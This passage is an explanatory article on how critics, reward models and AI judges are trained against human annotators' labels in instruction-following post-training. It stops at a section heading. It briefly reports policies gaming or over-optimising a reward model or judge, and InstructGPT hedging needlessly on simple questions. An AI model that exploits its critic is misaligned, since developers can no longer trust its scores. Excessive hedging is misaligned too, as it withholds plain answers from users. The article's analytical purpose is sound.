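# Human feedback as the reference for AI critic models in instruction-following training

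## How instruction-following models are trained and where critics come in

Instruction-following language models are systems such as ChatGPT that take a written request and try to do what the writer wanted. Developers build them in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model using examples of good answers and judgements about which answers are better. At first those judgements came from annotators, people paid to write, compare or correct answers. Annotators cannot judge everything a model writes during training, so developers train or prompt other models, called critics, to give the judgement an annotator would have given. Whether a critic is a suitable substitute depends on what the annotators recorded, how the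 critic uses those records, and how its judgements are checked against theirs.

A base model needs post-training because it continues text, and continuing a request is often different from carrying it out. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave two models the same prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pre-training, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, wrote two sentences about Bush's terms and stopped.

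*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports the same behavior in GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. Both outputs are reasonable guesses at what might come next on a web page. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, which shows that the problem was inconsistent use of its knowledge rather than simply a lack of it.

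### An instruction with several parts

Many requests contain more than one requirement. Annotators found explicit constraints, apart from safety ones, in 26.3% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that even the finished model did worse when a request had several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Suppose a model gives two answers to this instruction: "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. Use no more than three sentences, do not use the word 'mineral', and end with a question."

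**Answer A.** "The sea is salty because of all the fish and whales living in it, which let salt out of their bodies into the water. Over millions of years that salt has built up until you can taste it. Have you ever swallowed seawater by accident?"

**Answer B.** "Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them down to the sea. The sun turns seawater into vapour, but the salt stays behind. This has gone on for millions of years, so the sea has become very salty. Rivers taste fresh because new rain keeps filling them."

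Answer A follows every rule about form, but its explanation is false. Sea fish do get rid of salt, but they took that salt in with the seawater. Answer B gives the right explanation in words a child could follow, but it breaks the rules by running to a fourth sentence and not ending with a question. A parent would probably choose B, while someone checking the instruction line by line might well choose A, especially if its claim about fish sounded plausible.

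### The three steps of InstructGPT

Later work has used variations of the method that trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, or examples of the answers the model should produce. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their input as an instruction. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations.

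This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is still next-token prediction, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The model learns to give a higher probability to each successive token of the annotator's answer. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, explains that developers usually compute the error on the answer alone and treat the prompt as context. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, here the next token of the answer.

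A demonstration gives the policy one good answer and no information about bad ones. It is also slow to produce, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one. The second step therefore used rankings. For each of 33,207 prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine model answers. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so there were far more comparisons than prompts.

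OpenAI fitted a reward model on these comparisons, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other. If the annotator ranked B over A in the salt example, the reward model learns to score B higher, but the label doesn't record whether the reason was accuracy, length or tone. The labels were also noisy. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were labeled by only one annotator.

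The third step used 31,144 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy so that high-scoring answers became more likely. OpenAI ran this for 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt. In outline, the quantity to be maximised for prompt $x$ and answer $y$ was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

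where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy gives its answers much higher probability than the fine-tuned model did, and $\beta$, which OpenAI set at 0.02, fixes how much that costs. The penalty is there to limit over-optimisation, in which the critic's score keeps rising while people like the answers less.

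Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the policy had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it by using a separate group of annotators who had produced no training data. This group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, but it came from the same vendors, and neither group consisted of the customers who had written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular set of contractors, who were working from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote.

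### Why the third step needs a critic

InstructGPT's figures suggest that the third step did not involve too many answers for people to read. Annotators had already ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,207 prompts, or roughly 133,000 to 299,000 answers in total, which is about the scale of the third step.

OpenAI updated the policy after each batch of 512 answers, and each batch came from the newly updated policy, so people could not have graded the answers in advance. Without a critic, they would have had to grade 512 answers, wait for the update, and repeat this 500 times for a single training run. OpenAI trained policies of three sizes, in more than one variant, and used the same reward model for all of them.

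The drawback is that in the third step the reward model replaces annotators on answers that none of them saw. As training continues, the policy producing those answers also becomes less like the models whose answers the annotators ranked. Most of the comparison data came from the supervised models, and only some from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI could repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, but this reduces the difference only until training resumes and the policy changes again.

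### PPO, DPO and the other meaning of "critic"

InstructGPT's third step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes answers more likely when they score better than expected and less likely when they score worse, and it limits how much the policy gains from any single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) does this by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio further brings no extra gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, clipping to this range averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

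To determine whether an answer did better than expected, PPO usually uses a second network, the value function, which predicts how much reward the policy will receive. The reinforcement learning literature calls the policy the actor and the value function the critic, and Schulman and colleagues label their algorithm "Actor-Critic Style". This critic is different from one that judges answers in an annotator's place, because it forecasts the reward model's score and has no separate access to what people prefer. The two are easy to confuse in InstructGPT, where OpenAI initialised the value function from the reward model. *WildTrace* describes GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, as doing without the critic model. This means that GRPO removes the value function, but it still needs a source of reward.

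Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does remove the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same trade-off between reward and drift that InstructGPT used. For any reward function, the best policy under that trade-off is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled to sum to one. Run backwards, the formula means that every policy implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and what remains can be trained directly on human comparisons:

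$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Minimising this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the policy most on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order.

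DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so in principle it can run without a critic. However, the pairs must still be labeled, often by a model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes both human and model labeling. For constraints in instructions, such as a length limit, people constructed and annotated the pairs. For open-ended writing, the developers sampled answers from the model and used scores from an in-house reward model to choose which answers went into the pairs.

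### Critics that write, and critics that use no new labels

A reward model might give answer A 0.4 and answer B 1.1, and nobody could tell from the numbers why. Other critics write critiques, which state what is wrong with an answer, for example that B has four sentences when the limit was three, or that the salt does not come from fish. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the critiques feed its training. This reduces human labelling, but the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that the finished model's behaviour then depends on how good the principles are.

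An AI judge is a general language model that is prompted or specially trained to evaluate answers in place of an annotator. Its verdict may be a score or a choice between two answers. Judges often write critiques as well. For example, *CDRRM* (2026) fine-tunes its judge to write a justification before stating which answer is better.

Current post-training adds further stages. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that puts an open base model through eight stages without commissioning any new human annotation. In the instruction-following stage, an AI judge supplied the reward using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The trained model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows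 precise constraints, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, which tests whether it keeps to instructions over a conversation.

The team saw no serious gaming of the judge at this stage. They think this is because following instructions is close to what the policy already does, which leaves it little room to exploit the judge's mistakes. They considered the reward for general preference easier to game because the objective is open-ended, so they ran that stage last to limit how long the policy trained on it. Any human judgement in the recipe came indirectly, through public datasets and models that other people had trained.

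### What developers do with human labels

Any of these kinds of critic can be wrong. Developers usually check a critic's judgement against a reference label, which is the human judgement on the same item. They use these labels as training targets, as a filter on a model's judgements, and as a test set.

InstructGPT's reward model is a simple example of using human feedback as a training target. Training adjusted its parameters so that its scores reproduced the annotators' rankings as closely as possible. The human labels can also take a different form from the critic's output. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge scores each answer without seeing the other, while the human data consist only of choices between two answers. Training rewards the judge when it gives the higher score to the answer people chose. A second model, which writes the rubric, is rewarded in the same way.

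Filtering is useful for training critics that write critiques, because annotators rarely have time to write thousands of them. A developer might have a model compare answers A and B ten times, giving reasons each time. If the annotators preferred B, the developer discards every run that chose A and trains a new judge on the rest. Because the developer uses the human label to check only the verdict, the training data can include a run that chose B for its length as well as one that spotted a mistake in A.

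To test a critic, developers hold some labels back from training and count how often the critic agrees with them. OpenAI set aside 17,887 prompts to validate its reward model and split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets. A good result is evidence that the critic matches these annotators on similar answers. If most of the annotators had believed the story about the fish, a critic that preferred answer A would count as correct.

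## What human annotators record and how far they agree

Annotators produce reference labels by filling in a form under written guidelines, so the labels depend on the form's questions and the guidelines' priorities as well as on the answers being judged. InstructGPT is still one of the clearest examples, because Ouyang and colleagues published their hiring criteria, labelling interface and excerpts from their guidelines. Most developers now disclose much less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites research showing that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

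### How OpenAI chose its annotators and what they filled in

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with those of its own researchers and looked for about 75% agreement. It also wanted an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, though the final choice was subjective. This process favours people who already judge answers much as the researchers do, so some of the later agreement between contractors and researchers comes from hiring.

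For each prompt, an annotator first assessed the answers one at a time, scoring each from 1 to 7 for overall quality and making a series of yes/no judgements. These included whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, satisfied a constraint in the instruction, made things up, or gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked all four to nine answers, and ties were allowed.

OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, and it left out ties even though its interface encouraged them. It used the scores and yes/no fields to evaluate finished models. In the salt example, a note that answer B broke a constraint or that answer A included made-up information would not have been used to train the reward model.

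OpenAI also changed the form during the project. The form first asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but annotators had to speculate about how someone would eventually use the text. OpenAI replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

### What each kind of label leaves out

| Label | What a critic can learn from it | What is missing |
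|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One answer that a person considers good | How good other answers are, and which faults matter |
| Comparison | Which of two answers is better | The reason, and whether either answer is any good |
| Score | Roughly how good an answer is | Where the fault lies, and whether other people use the scale in the same way |
| Written criticism | Which faults the annotator noticed | Faults the annotator missed |
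| Edit | Which passages needed changing, and a possible replacement | The reason for each change, unless the editor writes it down |

An annotator who picks the less bad of two false answers produces the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Recent datasets record some of what this leaves out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators chose one of six grades, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or said that neither was valid. They also explained their choice in a sentence or two.

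People score an answer differently depending on what they see next to it. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that annotators gave to single answers with scores they gave to both answers in a pair. The two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons, possibly because annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers together. This inconsistency weakens the apparent advantage of scores over comparisons, which is that two scores can also be turned into a ranking.

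Written criticism and edits take more work to collect. Annotators for a related NVIDIA dataset, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), wrote two to ten sentences about how helpful each answer was. A separate group then edited answers using this feedback. Early on, some editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they themselves disliked. Their edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. The team thought this was partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. An edit can therefore reflect what was easy to change as well as what was wrong.

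The editors didn't record which feedback they used, so the team later asked a language model to infer this by comparing the feedback with each editor's summary of the changes. The edits also cover only answers of middling quality. The team excluded answers that most annotators considered perfectly helpful, because they left nothing to improve, and those that most considered not helpful at all, because they needed rewriting from scratch.

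### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The held-out annotators, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time even though they had not taken the screening test. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time.

These percentages are difficult to interpret because two people who guess will sometimes give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

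$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own overall proportion of each verdict.

Suppose two annotators check whether 100 answers meet a length limit, and each says yes to 80 of them. They both say yes to 70 answers and both say no to 10, so they agree on 80%. By chance alone, they would both say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. If each annotator had said yes to only half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

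InstructGPT's agreement rates are moderate when measured by kappa. If annotators chose between two answers, with no ties and each position winning half the time, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 and 77.3% to about 0.55. This much disagreement limits how often any critic can match the labels.

When annotators use several grades, researchers often calculate a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of three grades counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which is close to perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 0.268 and 0.389 for two other datasets.

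The HelpSteer3-Preference annotators were more specialised, with degrees required for science questions and software experience for code, but filtering probably also explains much of the difference. Three to five people labelled each item. The developers kept the three labels that agreed most, and removed the item if even those differed by more than two grades or if anyone had said that neither answer was valid. If five annotators gave grades of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second answer, the combined label would be 2, the rounded average of the first three. It would not show that two people had clearly preferred the first answer.

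Filtering labels by agreement has some justification. When the HelpSteer3 team inspected its early written feedback, annotators whose verdict was far from everyone else's were usually mistaken. But *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, acknowledges that annotators can also differ because of personal preference, and the filter removes those labels too.

### Whose judgement the labels record

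InstructGPT's annotators had not written most of the prompts they judged, so OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer wanted and to skip very unclear prompts. But the annotators couldn't see how a customer planned to use the answer. The customers who wrote prompts were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Among the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

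The guidelines could change which answer annotators preferred. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. An annotator following the first rule might prefer answer A about the sea, which has the three sentences and closing question that the parent asked for. Under the second rule, its false claim about fish should count heavily against it. OpenAI therefore trained its reward model on different priorities from those it used to evaluate the resulting policy. The later guidelines still allowed a much more helpful answer to win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice.

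OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately.

The company that supplies the annotators may also affect their verdicts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI usually judged one answer clearly better, while those hired through Translated, who handled the languages other than English, more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

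Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, took the opposite approach to OpenAI's. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, let them write their own prompts, and gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. Participants rated answers from 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100.

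The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. Rankings also varied by topic, with one model doing well in controversial conversations and poorly in ordinary ones. Even PRISM covered only English-speaking online workers, and its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

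### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

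| Cause | Example of what divided annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Whether a question about necklaces needed 53 words or 356 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous instruction | Whether "pretend you are a server" meant describing one or imitating its screen | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Which nonsense-verse recipe for refried beans was better | 14% | 22% |
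| Technical level | How much physics to use in explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Whether an answer had a mistake, and how much it mattered | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and how it should phrase a refusal. More careful reading wouldn't remove most of these disagreements. The percentages are approximate because identifying the causes required judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.

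Carelessness is most likely to matter when annotators look for errors, since one may check a claim that another accepts. If most annotators miss the same mistake, it won't show up as disagreement.

People with different values can also judge the same answer differently. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked close variants of "Does God exist?". Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted within groups of near-identical prompts like this one, so they were not due only to people asking about different things.

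Some annotators disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for PRISM participants who had rated an identical exchange more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers from people who have no real opinion. Another 14 were constructed preferences, meaning judgements people formed on the spot from whatever seemed important. For instance, one participant gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases suggested carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

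The sample is small and contains only ratings already known to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the ratings largely by the subject of the exchange. They called the "Hello" ratings non-attitudes because they thought a greeting gave people nothing to have an opinion about. But PRISM participants usually rated several answers together, so the scores may instead have differed because an ordinary greeting seemed better beside worse answers.

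The same researchers found that wording strongly affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators score how harmful prompts are. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 and a reworded version 0. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Averaging more labels may not remove the effect of annotators' inconsistency. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators can still be wrong, since someone who calls every prompt extremely harmful is also consistent. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal every misunderstanding either. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative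 and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while answering different questions.

### What a majority vote discards

The majority label is B whether three of five annotators prefer answer B or all five do, so it doesn't show how close the vote was, who dissented or why. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, enough to distinguish an even split from a consensus. About two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English.

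A vote can also make the most popular answer look like the only acceptable one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority acceptance, so keeping a single winner would have discarded an answer that most judges accepted. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, and a Malaysian might reasonably accept either year.

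Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers often reflect a coherent local or cultural point of view. The 79% figure is weak evidence for this. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The argument depends more on the reasons participants wrote down. Still, forcing participants to choose between answers would have hidden how often they were content with more than one.

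In PRISM, no model was the first choice of most people. The most popular model in the US sample had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or fewer they saw. Average ratings could also hide differences between groups. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model instead of 100 representative Americans, the average rating across the whole US sample was at least as good, but non-white participants were worse off.

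*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends publishing each annotator's label, much as a court rules by majority but publishes the dissenting opinions. Individual labels are only useful, though, if the critic can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. They had more success with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer.

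## Training a critic to predict which answer people prefer

A comparison records which answer an annotator chose, so a critic trained on comparisons learns to predict those choices. InstructGPT's reward model did this by giving each answer a single number. Many newer critics write out their reasons before they score the answers or pick one, but developers have usually trained them on the same kind of data. This lets developers reuse existing comparisons, but a record of the annotator's choice doesn't show whether the critic's reasons are good.

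### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model scores answers one at a time, so its developers need a rule that connects two scores with a choice between two answers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

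where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores imply a 50% chance for each answer. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 imply a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and a gap of three points would make it 95%.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Training also adjusts the scores more when the model gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. In this example, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case, where training widens the gap, and 0.73 in the second, where training narrows it.

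If 73 of every 100 annotators would choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' scores is one point. In principle, the gap therefore reflects how divided people are. But most of OpenAI's comparisons came from a single annotator, so the reward model could learn how divided people are only by generalising across similar comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree, which suggests that this generalisation often fails.

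The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that an answer is good, and scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Before starting reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the scores so that its annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. A single number per answer also cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone.

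To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and replaced its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a score. They used a model with 6 billion parameters even when training the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

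Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $D$ for the set of comparisons, and $K$ for the number of answers the annotator ranked, which form $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. Dividing by this number stops a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). The rest is the DPO loss with $r_\theta$ in place of the policy's implied reward.

Comparisons from the same ranking overlap, since each of nine answers appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together, it trained the reward model on the same answers in many separate updates. The model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning details of those answers that didn't help with new ones. OpenAI then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same update, and the reward model became much more accurate on validation data. This also took less computation,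 because the network processed each of the nine answers once instead of eight times.

### How well the scores predicted annotators' choices

A reward model might learn the habits of particular annotators. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They held out each group in turn, with three training runs each time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%.

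The drop is small, so most of what the reward models learned applied to more than a few individuals. However, all five groups worked on the same project under the same guidelines.

InstructGPT's reward model may have had room to improve on its accuracy of 72.4%, even though the training annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If about 84% of annotators would choose the same answer in every pair, two annotators would agree about 73% of the time, but a critic that always chose the majority's answer would match 84% of individual labels. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the same critic would match only about 73%. Both cases give the same agreement rate, so that rate alone does not show how much the reward model could have improved.

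### Writing a critique before giving a score

A scalar reward model scores an answer without first writing out any intermediate findings. A critic that writes a critique can note that the answer about the sea has four sentences, compare this with the limit of three, and use the result when it gives its score.

Critiques to train on are hard to find because most comparison datasets contain none. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed Critic-RM, which trains a model as a critic using critiques the model wrote itself. For each answer in a human-labelled pair, this instruction-following model writes several critiques, each with a score. Critic-RM keeps the critiques whose scores agree with the annotator's choice, then summarises and ranks them to improve the set.

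Yu and colleagues describe a critique as a hidden step between the answer and the preference:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{z^+,\,z^-} P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid z^+, z^-, x)\; p(z^+ \mid y^+, x)\; p(z^- \mid y^-, x)$$

$z^+$ and $z^-$ are critiques of the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. The formula averages the probability of the preference over all the critiques an ideal evaluator might write, weighting each by how likely it is. No such evaluator is available, so Critic-RM uses the model's own filtered critiques.

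The finished critic has two output layers on the same network, one that writes the critique and one that produces a score from the answer and the critique. Training focuses first on writing critiques and gradually shifts towards scoring. Yu and colleagues chose this order because a model benefits from seeing many different critiques of an answer, whereas a reward model overfits easily.

The Critic-RM paper reports that its method improved accuracy in predicting preferences by 3.7–7.3% over standard reward models and AI judges. Its critiques also helped language models correct faulty reasoning, raising their accuracy by 2.5–3.2%. This improvement is evidence that the critiques sometimes identify real mistakes, since a critique that merely accompanied the right score wouldn't help correct an answer.

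Filtering by score can still remove good critiques. Suppose an annotator compared two answers about the sea and preferred B because it was accurate. The model might give A eight out of ten for meeting every requirement about form, and B five out of ten for including a fourth sentence and not ending with a question. Both critiques would be true, but Critic-RM would discard them because A scored higher than the answer the annotator preferred.

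Two other methods from 2024 obtain critiques from a different model. According to Yu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues added synthetic critiques from an existing language model to each answer and trained a reward model to read both. This reward model doesn't learn to write critiques, so another model has to supply one for each new answer it scores. Critique-out-Loud, by Ankner and colleagues, trains one model to write the critique and give the score.

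Yu and colleagues object that such methods typically need a stronger model as a teacher, which is expensive and unavailable to developers of the strongest models. Critic-RM doesn't need a stronger teacher, but it can only choose among critiques the model could already write.

### Judges rewarded for matching the human choice

Critic-RM is trained to imitate critiques that have passed a filter. In 2025, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train judges that reason at length before choosing an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that two of these judges, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, are still trained largely on whether the final verdict is correct. J1, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning before a verdict.

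*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The critic evaluates the same pair of answers several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, the successor to PPO that needs no value function, then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

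Suppose the annotators preferred answer B, and six of the judge's eight attempts chose it. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73. If all eight attempts had chosen the same answer, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the pair.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. As with filtering by verdict, training therefore reinforces a correct choice equally whether its stated reason was sound, superficial or false.

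Reasoning judges have nevertheless done well at predicting preferences, especially for questions with checkable answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, collected results on RM-Bench, which tests whether critics recognise subtle differences between answers. A 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 91.8% in mathematics, compared with 59.2% for a scalar reward model with 27 billion parameters. In code the scores were 74.1% and 56.6%. In ordinary chat the gap was much smaller, at 74.2% to 71.8%. The two critics come from different base models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

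Comparisons between papers are even less certain. The 8-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 73.4% overall on RM-Bench, slightly above the 70.1% of a scalar reward model of the same size. But different research groups reported those scores, and another judge, RewardAnything-8B, scored 83.1% in one group's results and 71.7% in another's.

### How often the right verdict has the wrong reason

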